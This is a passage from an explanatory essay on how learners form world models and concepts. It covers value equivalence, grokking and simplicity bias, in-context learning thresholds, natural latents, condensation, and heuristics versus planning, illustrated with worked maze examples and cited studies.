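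They also assume that the system does not influence the signal, so the result does not directly cover an animal that acts on its surroundings. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) adds that the derivation requires the system's free energy (the energy available to do work) to fall as the system settles after each change. The effect may matter for molecular machines that run close to the limits of efficiency, but it is probably negligible for brains and computer chips, which use far more energy than this minimum on every operation.

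### Control can need less than prediction

An agent can get good results without predicting everything it could observe. Suppose a door leads at random to a kitchen or a cellar, with equal probability. To a hungry mouse, the kitchen is worth 10 points, the cellar 0, and a nearby shed 5. A model in which the door always leads to the shed is wrong every time, but it gives the door the correct average value of 5 points, so the mouse will make the same choices as it would with a true model.

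*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are interchangeable for planning. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state. A planner computes it by repeating a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the average value of the next state, slightly discounted for the delay. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, so it can use the smaller one.

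A new goal can expose the difference. If the mouse is cold, the kitchen might be worth 8 points, the cellar nothing and the shed 1. The door is then worth 4 points, but only 1 under the false model. Grimm and colleagues prove that each policy or function added to the set can only reduce the number of equivalent models, until only the true model remains.

The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free transition probabilities. One value function puts one condition on each of the 100 pairs of state and action, which leaves 1,800 probabilities free. It takes 19 sufficiently different value functions to fix them all. This fits Richens and colleagues' finding that agents with many goals need a full model because their goals vary, while an agent with few goals can manage with a crude one.

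Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on small tasks, including moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models of limited capacity on data from random actions, some to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to give the right values. Agents that planned with the second kind did better, especially when the models were very small. A small model trained for accuracy uses part of its capacity on details that affect no decision. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticizes ordinary model learning for ignoring what the model will be used for.

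Grimm and colleagues interpret several successful AI systems as applications of the principle. One is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with a learned model. The model had to support good predictions of values and moves, but it did not have to reproduce the board. This only partly supports the general claim about learners. Limited capacity favours compact models, but the most compact adequate model for an agent with a narrow range of tasks may misdescribe the world.

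### When a network stops memorising

A neural network can memorize its training examples or find a rule that produces them. Take addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could store the answer to each of the 144 possible sums, or it could learn to add the numbers and subtract 12 from any total above 12. If it trains on only half of the sums, both methods can give perfect answers on those, but only the rule works for the other half.

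Networks sometimes memorise their training examples first and learn the rule much later, with no new examples in between. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It can happen under weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly after each training step. Once the network fits its training data, errors no longer push the weights in any particular direction, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The network drifts through settings that all fit the data, towards those with the smallest weights.

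Why small weights should go with general rules is less obvious. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total weight of a network that computes the function grows as

K / log₂ K.

The logarithm arises because a network stores information mainly through which of its possible connections it uses, and picking one connection out of n takes about log₂ n bits. If the formula held exactly at these sizes, a 1,000-bit rule would need a total weight of about 100 units, and a memorised table of a million bits would need about 50,000.

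The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may never find. Musat also doubts that the match extends from this network to all the networks that fit the data. Still, the theorem explains how weight decay can limit description length even when the network has more capacity than it needs.

### How many tasks it takes

In clock arithmetic, a general rule and a memorised table fit the training data equally well, so only simplicity can favour one over the other. A harder test is whether a network learns a general rule even when memorising would fit the training data better.

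In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict numbers. Each task had a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and had to predict the next sum. All its training examples came from a fixed set of tasks, and the researchers varied the size of that set.

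The network could memorise the tasks in the set, work out which best fitted the examples, and predict accordingly. This gives the lowest possible training error but fails on new tasks. Alternatively, it could estimate the weights directly from the examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task.

With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memoriser, and with more tasks they behaved more like ridge regression. To find where this change happened, the researchers gave the networks more training examples without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples made the networks more like the memoriser. Above it, the extra examples made them more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have reduced their training error further. These tasks had eight hidden weights. The threshold rose only to about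 32,000 tasks with 16 weights and about 65,000 with 32, although there were vastly more possible tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the networks somewhat less accurate.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such results as a trade between error and complexity. After N training steps, their formula for the log odds that the network memorises is

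γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's training error is, and ΔK^β is a penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing each strategy's code and data with ordinary compression software. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the network's behaviour.

The penalty stays fixed during training while the benefit of lower error accumulates, so the formula predicts that a network will often generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of grokking. With more tasks, the memoriser is more complex and the switch comes later. If α were one half, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time before the switch.

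With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well for the weighted sums, for guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn, and for labelling items. For the weighted sums, it accounted for 97% of the variation. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that their networks in the urn setting slowly moved towards memorising, even with many tasks. This conflicts with the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold, more training only strengthens the general rule. Some apparent thresholds may be due to training that ended before the network switched to memorising.

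### Races between circuits

In a later experiment, reported in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds with different causes. They trained small transformers on long sequences drawn from ten symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. Every sequence came from one of K sets of transition probabilities. The network could memorise all K sets and identify the right one, or it could count the transitions in the current sequence.

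With fewer than about 94 sets, networks went directly to memorising. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, they first learned to count and eventually switched to memorising. With more than 7,000, they should count indefinitely, though the researchers extrapolated this second threshold from how long the switch took with fewer sets.

The first threshold depends on which circuit forms faster. Once one part of the network predicts well, it takes over the output, and the other part receives little further training. When the researchers slowed down only the counting circuit, without changing what the network could represent, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the memorising circuit a head start by supplying the identity of the set in use, the threshold rose about tenfold. The second threshold seems to reflect capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the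 part that retrieves the stored probabilities lowered this threshold by a factor of ten.

These results complicate the idea that limited resources lead learners to compact rules. A network with 100 sets to learn has room to store them all, and eventually does. It uses the compact rule for a while only because that rule is quicker to learn.

### Networks with room to spare

Large networks may not be short of storage. The main network in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues had about 1.6 million weights, by the usual count for its design, while the 32,768 tasks at its threshold contain only 262,144 hidden numbers. A lack of storage space probably did not force the network to generalise, although retrieving stored tasks also takes capacity.

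Learners with more memory tend to memorise more. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less. But *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that extra width only delayed the switch away from retrieving stored tasks. As the width rose from 32 to 512, the switch moved from 5.0 to 8.6 on the paper's scale of task diversity, and the last increase in width added only 0.3. The networks switched mainly because each task had fewer examples as the number of tasks grew, so a learner with plenty of memory can still be short of data. When the researchers maintained the amount of data per task, the networks kept retrieving stored tasks.

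Networks also tend to compute simple functions before any training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) examined small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, most of them patternless. But when the researchers set the weights at random, the functions that came up most often were all simple.

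Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias explains why networks generalise. They trained similar networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. The researchers then weakened the bias by starting the networks with larger random weights. These networks still fitted the training data but did much worse on the test when the true function was simple.

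Even the weakened networks were strongly biased towards simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias did not make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function falls about as fast, the complex functions are together more likely than the simple ones.

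The bias helps only when the target function is simple. All the networks in the experiment did badly on very complex targets, and Mingard and colleagues note that no learner beats any other when averaged over every possible target. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also objects that recent explanations of generalisation lack the kind of proof that classical theory has. Classical theory proves that a learner will generalise if it chooses from a small enough class of models, which is how the counting argument about 20-bit rules works. The recent explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that a network ends up with. The experiments show that simplicity and generalisation go together for suitable problems, but they do not guarantee that the two will go together on a new problem.

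### Shortcuts are compact too

A rule can be short, predict well and still miss the cause. Marty and colleagues give the example of a network that has to tell water birds from land birds. In most photographs the water birds are on water, so the network can do well by using only the background. This shortcut is simpler than a description of beaks and feet, but it fails when a water bird is photographed on land.

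Their theory predicts when a learner will abandon a shortcut. With few examples, the shortcut gives the smaller description length, as the lamp did for the mouse. With more examples, encoding the shortcut's mistakes takes more bits than the extra length of the causal rule. Still more data can lead the learner away from the causal rule. If each photographer's pictures have subtle marks that reveal where they were taken, a long rule that uses the marks along with everything else will eventually predict best, but it will fail on a new photographer's pictures.

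They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to classify each digit as below or above five. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour was a simple but less reliable clue, and a watermark at the edge of the image was very reliable but required the network to memorise many patterns. Marty and colleagues report that as the amount of data changed, the networks changed the features they relied on in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

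So neither a short description nor a large amount of data guarantees a causal model, but more varied data can help. Suppose the mouse's family also lives in a second maze, where the lamp is right only half the time and the valve is as reliable as before. If the mice spend equal time in each maze, the lamp is right on 70% of evenings overall and saves only 0.12 bits per evening. The lamp rule takes 20 bits to state and would need 168 evenings to save that many, but by then the valve rule already gives a much shorter total description. An ideal compressor would start using the valve after about 109 evenings and never use the lamp.

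## How a model divides into concepts

A mouse that lives in two mazes can store a separate copy of the rule for reading the valve for each maze, or one copy that it uses in both. A single copy takes less memory, and a correction the mouse makes in one maze also applies in the other. But a model can be short without having separate parts. For example, a formula can give route lengths without representing the doors. A learner with a compact model therefore may not have learned concepts.

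Three tests sharpen the earlier definition of a concept as a part of a model:

1. The learner uses it in many different predictions.
2. It can change while the rest of the model stays the same.
3. It summarises details that make little difference elsewhere.

| Candidate | Reuse | Separate change | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the air in a room | Helps predict how fast milk sours and when the heater comes on | Opening a window changes it and leaves the furniture alone | Replaces the speeds of countless molecules, which hardly matter one by one |
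| Dog | Helps predict barking, tail-wagging and an interest in sausages | A learner can discover that dogs swim without revising what it knows about doors | Leaves out the position of every hair |
| Average brightness of 50 pixels picked at random from a camera image | Predicts little about any object | Shifts whenever anything moves across one of the pixels | Leaves out which object each pixel belongs to, which matters a great deal |

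"Dog" passes the test less well than temperature, because the details it omits sometimes matter. For example, you need to know a dog's breed to predict whether it will fit through a cat flap. The 50 pixels are slightly useful, since their average brightness falls if someone turns off the lights. But almost any other 50 pixels would show the same change, so the useful concept is the lighting rather than that set of pixels.

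### What reuse saves

Suppose a model needs the same 20-bit pattern, such as a description of how doors behave, in ten places. Writing it out every time takes 200 bits. The learner could store it once and put a 3-bit pointer to it in each place, which takes 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 bits. This saves space from the second use onward, since two copies take 40 bits and one copy with two pointers takes 26.

Real doors differ, so the learner may also need, say, four bits per door for its width and how it opens. The total is then 90 bits, compared with 240 for ten full descriptions.

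Pointers get longer as the library grows, because three bits can distinguish only eight patterns. With about a thousand patterns, each pointer needs ten bits, and describing the ten identical doors takes 120 bits. With about a million, a pointer of fixed length is as long as the pattern it replaces. A useful library therefore holds a limited number of patterns that come up often.

Some computer programs are designed to build libraries like this, a technique called library learning. They solve a batch of problems by writing short programs, look for fragments that recur in those short programs, and save the fragments as routines for later use. Because the search for shared fragments is built in, library learning cannot show whether ordinary training would produce a library.

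### Natural latents

Two learners could save bits with different libraries. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when their concepts must nevertheless match. They treat a concept as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model posits to explain what the learner observes. A latent variable is "natural" over several pieces of the world if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, the pieces are independent, so none of them carries any further information about the others.
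- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent from each piece alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the motions of molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

A die shows why this makes concepts translatable. Suppose half the dice in a bag are fair and half are loaded so that they land on six half the time. You draw one and roll it 1,000 times. In 500 rolls, a fair die gives about 83 sixes and a loaded one about 250, and chance rarely shifts either number by more than 30. You can therefore tell whether the die is loaded from either the first 500 rolls or the last 500. Once you know whether it is loaded, the two halves are independent.

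A second learner might explain the rolls differently, perhaps by the position of the die's centre of gravity. We assume only that this learner's latent also makes the two halves independent. For any fixed value of the latent, we can still tell from either half whether the die is loaded, and the two answers always agree. But two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of the second learner's latent must therefore correspond to just one answer, "loaded" or "fair".

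If the second latent is also natural, the argument works in both directions, and the two latents match one to one. If it satisfies only mediation, it may contain extra information. For example, a learner with the concept "red and loaded" could translate it into "loaded", but translating back would require seeing the colour.

The guarantee even covers a learner that memorises. Such a learner could use a complete record of the first 500 rolls as its latent, which satisfies mediation trivially because nothing about the first half remains unknown. "Loaded" can be translated from this record only if the first half alone reveals it, and the same holds for a record of the second half. Wentworth and Lorell use this argument to prove that, in their setting, no condition weaker than redundancy would give the same guarantee.

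Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem tolerates small errors. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and we flip it in two batches of 1,000, the second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first. It leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, mainly because of coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

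A weaker form of redundancy requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one piece is missing. If each of the 1,000 die rolls is a separate piece, one roll gives little information about the bias, but any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell's limit on the error gets worse as the number of pieces grows, so they recommend grouping the rolls into two halves.

Many useful latents are not natural. In the two-armed maze, a single sniff points to the correct arm 80% of the time. If two mice take one sniff each, their sniffs are independent given the food's location, but each sniff leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that location. The theorem then only weakly constrains how another learner would explain the sniffs. If each mouse took 25 independent sniffs and went by the majority, it would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, and the location would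 be very nearly natural.

The theorem assumes that the learners already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same pieces. It also does not prove that either learner will use a natural latent when one exists. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to use one, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the pieces have in common.

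They also note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If a baby had to consider every way of sorting 100 objects into dogs and other things, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Each labelled object would rule out half of those remaining, so the baby would need all 100 labels. A baby that needs only three or four must already have something close to the concept. But this does not show that the concept came from the environment, since babies also share a type of brain.

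### Filing shared information once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is also meant to explain why learners would agree on concepts. It starts from the effort of looking things up. Demski (2025) illustrates this in *Condensation* with an information desk whose clerks keep what they know in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The effort is measured by the total amount of text fetched.

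*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One word carries two bits of information. Two words together carry only three bits, because they share a topic, and all three words carry four bits.

| Bits fetched for a question about | One word | Two words | Three words |
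|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each full word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One notebook for the topic and one for each remaining choice | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single notebook is as short as possible, but a visitor who asks about one word has to take all of it. The last arrangement is just as short overall, and no visitor has to take more than the answers require. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski describes the difference from ordinary compression as "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the stored information answers a typical question.

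The tags matter too. If the topic notebook has no tag for the first word, that word's own notebook has to repeat the topic, and a question about the first two words again takes four bits to answer.

The topic is also a natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once you know it. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that every exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation, so the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Condensation is more general because it allows concepts that only some observations share. In their example, points on a plane fall into four clusters, arranged in two groups. A group's centre helps explain every point in the group, while a cluster's centre helps explain only the points in that cluster.

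Two perfect condensations of the same data need not match notebook by notebook. Eisenstat's theorem guarantees a match only when each concept is taken together with the broader concepts above it. For imperfect condensations, the correspondence can be even looser. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at a time. One learner might summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another might choose different times. Eisenstat expects that each variable in one summary can be estimated from a few variables in the other, without any one-to-one match. He also calls for less artificial examples than those the theory has so far.

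Some data cannot be condensed well at all. Suppose two doors are independently open or shut with equal probability, and a bell rings whenever they match. The first door, the second door and the bell take one bit each to record. No two of these facts share any information, so there is nothing to store once and use for both. Yet any two determine the third, so storing the three separately takes three bits when two would be enough. Demski notes that this kind of interaction rules out perfect condensation in general.

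Demski also points out that the theory ignores the computation needed to answer a question from the notebooks, and that its rule for fetching them seems artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time and storage were unlimited, the desk could keep a lookup table with a separate answer to every question. Condensation, like the earlier arguments for models, therefore depends on which resources are scarce.

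Kirchner used Eisenstat's score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. One was a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder scored better, and its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But when the network had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated, principal component analysis scored better. The autoencoder had split one 50-way choice into separate features such as "the word is gym" and "the word is pen". Kirchner did not test the theory's main claim, that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

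### When the data leave the parts open

A learner can fit its observations perfectly and still divide the world in an unexpected way. Suppose dots appear on a screen, and their horizontal and vertical distances from the centre vary independently, each following the same bell curve. The obvious model has a horizontal part and a vertical part. Another model uses distances along the two diagonals, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve because the dots form a round cloud. Both models make the same predictions, so no number of further dots would help choose between them.

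The same problem arises with any two independent quantities that vary continuously, not only those that follow bell curves. You can stretch each one until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair and then reverse the stretching. The two new quantities are independent and have the same distributions as the originals, but each is a mixture of both originals. A learner that looks only for independent causes behind its observations therefore cannot know that it has found the right ones.

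A lever that moved the dot sideways would distinguish the two models, because it would change one part of the first but both parts of the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same gap between observation and intervention in the representations that networks learn. The second test for a concept, separate change, is therefore partly causal.

Comparing different kinds of things can also help a learner identify concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can separate what is unique to each of two classes from the other class's concepts. For example, it could isolate stripes by comparing zebras with horses. The proof requires sufficiently varied data and a learner that uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does.

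Another approach restricts how concepts can combine. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) assume that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a dog's legs and body affect each other's appearance in many ways, while a dog and a door may do little more than hide part of each other. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct artificial images of several objects, penalizing it for using too many latent variables and for interactions between concepts. The network separated the objects about as well as networks built with more explicit assumptions about objects.

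Even if a network has learned the right concepts, they may share neurons. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a language model's internal activity is a weighted mixture of signals about how probable each hidden concept is, given the text so far, but not that each concept has its own neuron. The proof assumes that the text nearly determines the concepts and that the possible next words are varied enough.

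A network can even hold more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, each as a pattern of activity:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Door | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the concept's entry in the table and adds the results. If only the dog is present, the reading is 1 for dog and −0.5 for door and rain. If the dog and the door are both present, the reading is 0.5 for each of them and −1 for rain. But if all three are present, the patterns cancel out and every reading is 0, the same as for an empty scene. The arrangement saves neurons as long as the three rarely occur together.

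Changing one of these neurons affects more than one concept, so neurons fail the test of separate change. The patterns do somewhat better, since adding more of the dog pattern changes the dog reading twice as much as the others. A network can therefore have concepts even if they share neurons, but the sharing makes them interfere with one another.

### Pressures that could produce parts

A model may divide into separate parts because the learner faces varied tasks. Suppose a mouse has to make some predictions about food and others about cats. Nayebi proves that if the mouse has low average regret, its memory must preserve the distinctions that each group of predictions requires.

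This result is stronger for groups that are more common. Take pairs of histories that call for opposite bets about cats, because some event has at least a 75% chance after one history and at most a 25% chance after the other. Suppose the mouse's average regret is 1%. If half of all its bets are about cats, such pairs can look identical in its memory in at most 6% of cases. If a tenth are about cats, the limit rises to 30%, and if a hundredth are, the result sets no limit.

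Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It concerns what the memory contains, not how it is organised. A mouse could satisfy the theorem with one tangled store, as long as it kept all the necessary distinctions.

Changing goals give a stronger reason for separate parts. If owls replace the cats but the food stays where it was, a lineage that handles food and predators separately has to change only one part. In a tangled lineage, almost any mutation that helps with owls might also make the animals worse at finding food. Selection should favour separate parts when some goals change while others stay the same. If the goals never change, the tangled design does just as well.

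### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks produced in very different ways. The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, with no fixed target. One lineage ended in a picture of a skull.

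The researchers then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, until it drew practically the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Each network's only inputs are positions in the picture, so they could also display every neuron's activity as a picture.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the same neurons shaped both sides of the skull. Other neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

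Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of representation "unified" and "factored", and the second "fractured" and "entangled". A fractured network uses several mechanisms where one would do, so it fails the test of reuse. An entangled network fails the test of separate change. Shared neurons alone probably do not explain the result, because the fracture and entanglement remained when the researchers looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once.

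The comparison is still limited because each network draws a single picture, and the skull is one of the most notable among thousands that users discovered. The networks also differed in their goals, not just in the method that produced them. The trained network had one fixed target, while the evolved one descended from many different pictures that somebody had liked. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed goal would often cause fracture too. If so, the history of goals may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

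Kumar and colleagues also looked for fracture in language models. When they told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly counted nine things in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. This suggests that it did not use one general method of addition, but six trials on an old model are weak evidence. They argue that correct answers from newer models would not rule out fracture either, because the network trained to draw the skull is fractured even though its output looks perfect.

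Later work suggests that gradient descent can produce more orderly representations if training rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to do a task and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. They also trained the first network to make that activity easy to reconstruct. When the task was to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, the neurons' patterns followed the butterfly's structure much more closely than with ordinary training.

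They then tested whether this helped a network to generalise on division modulo 97, a relative of clock arithmetic. In one run with ordinary weight decay, a transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Over eight runs of each method, adding the second network cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12, counting only the transformer's own training steps. Without weight decay, the second network could speed up generalisation more than a hundredfold.

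These experiments support the idea that pressure towards compact internal activity leads to better-organised models. However, the researchers added that pressure themselves, and ordinary training may supply too little of it.

### Do concepts depend on the observer?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that an environment contains a limited set of concepts that a wide variety of capable learners will come to use. This is a stronger claim than the theorem about natural latents. Critics reply that when learners share concepts, it is mostly because the learners are alike.

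One of their examples is a game on a six-by-six board, where each square is black or white at random. Two agents can see the whole board and flip any square, but neither has enough memory to list what to do with each one. The first agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second scores points for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the edge. Because they score differently, the first will need the concept "top half" and the second "central block", even though they have the same senses, memory and environment.

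This example shows that goals can create concepts, but it does not contradict the theorem. The squares are independent at the start, so no part of the board carries information about any other part. Neither "top half" nor "central block" is a natural latent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement.

Defenders of the hypothesis add that it concerns learners with broad abilities. An agent with one narrow goal may need only a few of the available concepts. If two such agents played on the same board, each would gain from predicting the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn the other's concept. A learner's senses might also matter less as its abilities grow. People cannot see radio waves, but they developed a concept of them once they could build instruments and test theories.

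Critics worry that such replies could make the hypothesis trivial. If learners need similar senses, limits and goals before they share concepts, we learn little from the hypothesis about a "wide variety" of learners. Defenders accept that the hypothesis would be false if broadly capable learners in the same environment kept acquiring different concepts because their goals differed. The board game does not test this, because both agents only have to colour squares.

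## Heuristics and planning built on a model

Concepts also let a learner use fewer rules. A mouse whose model contains the concept "shut door" can apply one rule, "if the door ahead is shut, turn back", to every shut door, including ones it has never seen. Without the concept, it might need a separate rule for every pattern of light and shadow that a shut door can produce.

A heuristic links a condition directly to an action. The condition may be something the learner senses now, such as a smell on the left, or something it has inferred or predicted, such as a shut gate three corridors away. Only the second kind of condition needs a model, so a learner with many heuristics may or may not have one.

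### From reflexes to planning

Ruthenis's *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes how rules and a model might develop together. Each heuristic consists of two functions. The function c examines part of the model M and returns 0 if some desired condition does not hold. The function g then computes values for A, the variables that the learner can set:

if c(M) = 0, do(A = g(M)).

M can include past states and predicted future ones. A reflex is the limiting case in which M contains only the current observations. Ruthenis's main example is a chess grandmaster, who might recognise a pattern that combines moves the opponent has played with moves the opponent may be planning, and answer with a memorised reply. Planned moves are not visible on the board, so this rule requires a model of the opponent.

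A learner that starts out knowing nothing can only guess at rules that link observations to actions, and keep those that bring rewards. As in Ruthenis's general argument, even this gives the learner some information about its environment. The account assumes that the learner can work out which rules deserve credit for a reward, but does not explain how.

The model then grows outwards from the variables the learner can observe or set. If it includes variables up to d links away, it can predict the next state only of those up to d − 1 links away, because the variables at its edge depend on others outside the model. Each further step of prediction loses another link. A mouse whose model reaches three links can therefore predict at most three steps ahead, and by the third step only its immediate surroundings.

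Rules can now refer to inferred and future states, which Ruthenis argues is necessary for controlling distant variables. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten observed variables, a condition can use any of 1,023 combinations. Adding 20 inferred variables raises this to more than a billion, most of them useless, so a learner could not search them blindly. Ruthenis expects rules to refer mainly to high-level concepts, which would shorten the search, but this is an assumption.

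Two rules may call for opposite actions. Ruthenis proposes that each rule has a weight, which increases when the rule receives credit, and that the learner usually follows the rule with the greater weight. This is also an assumption, which Ruthenis makes because the learner needs some way to settle conflicts.

Suppose the mouse learns early on to go to the dish when the lamp is lit, and this succeeds on 95% of evenings. Later its model grows to include the timer, and a rule based on the timer would succeed every evening. Ruthenis argues that the timer rule could never displace the lamp rule, which already has a lot of weight and captures most of the reward, so the mouse would keep following a proxy.

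Whether this happens depends on how the weights are calculated. If a rule's weight is its total past success, the lamp rule has 950 points after 1,000 evenings. The timer rule starts at zero and loses every conflict, so it is never used and stays at zero. If the weight is instead the average success per use, and the mouse occasionally tries the new rule, the timer rule soon overtakes the lamp rule. Ruthenis accepts that a learner which readily replaced its rules would avoid the trap, but thinks such a learner is unlikely without close outside supervision. The networks that Gibson and colleagues trained to predict sequences are a partial counterexample, because in many of them a second circuit eventually displaced the one that formed first.

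The action part of a heuristic, g, could be a fixed response, a lookup table, a calculation, or a search of the model for actions that would make the desired condition true. The grandmaster, for example, might search for moves after which the opponent's tactic fails. On this account, planning is a heuristic that uses such a search, and several heuristics could save memory by sharing the same search procedure. Ruthenis presents the search as one possibility for g and does not prove that selection would produce it.

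The definition is also circular, as Ruthenis acknowledges. The predicted future depends on the learner's actions, but the rule requires that prediction to choose those actions. One solution is to predict what would happen under a default action and then correct it.

### Habits and stored answers

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a different way to settle conflicts, in which habit and planning compete and the more reliable one controls behaviour. In their proposal, habits rely on stored values learned from past rewards, while planning uses a model to work out an action's value.

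Suppose a route has five links, and the mouse has a 95% chance of remembering each one correctly. A plan that uses all five is correct only 77% of the time. After hundreds of successful evenings, the habit of turning left at the first junction may be more reliable than the plan. If the experimenter moves a wall, past rewards become a poor guide and planning should work better. Planning should also work better early in learning, because one look at a corridor improves the mouse's estimate of every route that uses it.

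Control can therefore pass back and forth, whereas Ruthenis's heaviest rules tend to keep control. However, the learner needs a good estimate of its own reliability. A mouse that has not noticed the new wall has no reason to distrust its habit. In this account, habits are also separate from the model rather than built on it, since a stored value for "turn left" does not refer to walls or doors.

A heuristic can also be the stored result of earlier inference. To find the best sequence of nine left-or-right turns, a mouse might have to simulate 512 routes in its model, but storing the answer takes only nine bits. The mouse can then use a stored heuristic without consulting its model, so the heuristic can go out of date. For example, the rule "if you smell food on the left, go left" is no longer justified if food becomes rare enough on the left. The mouse will not discover this unless it repeats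 the inference or starts going hungry.

### When ignoring information helps

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer views models less favourably. He holds that a simple rule can outperform a more detailed method because the rule ignores information.

Suppose the maze has many feeding places. Their long-run averages have a standard deviation of one seed, but the amount at any one place varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of four seeds. The mouse already knows the overall average. It could expect that average everywhere, estimate each place's average from its visits there, or combine the two. To combine them after n visits to a place, it gives the average of those visits a weight of n/(n + 16) and the overall average the rest. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate.

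| Visits to each place | Overall average only | Separate estimates | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

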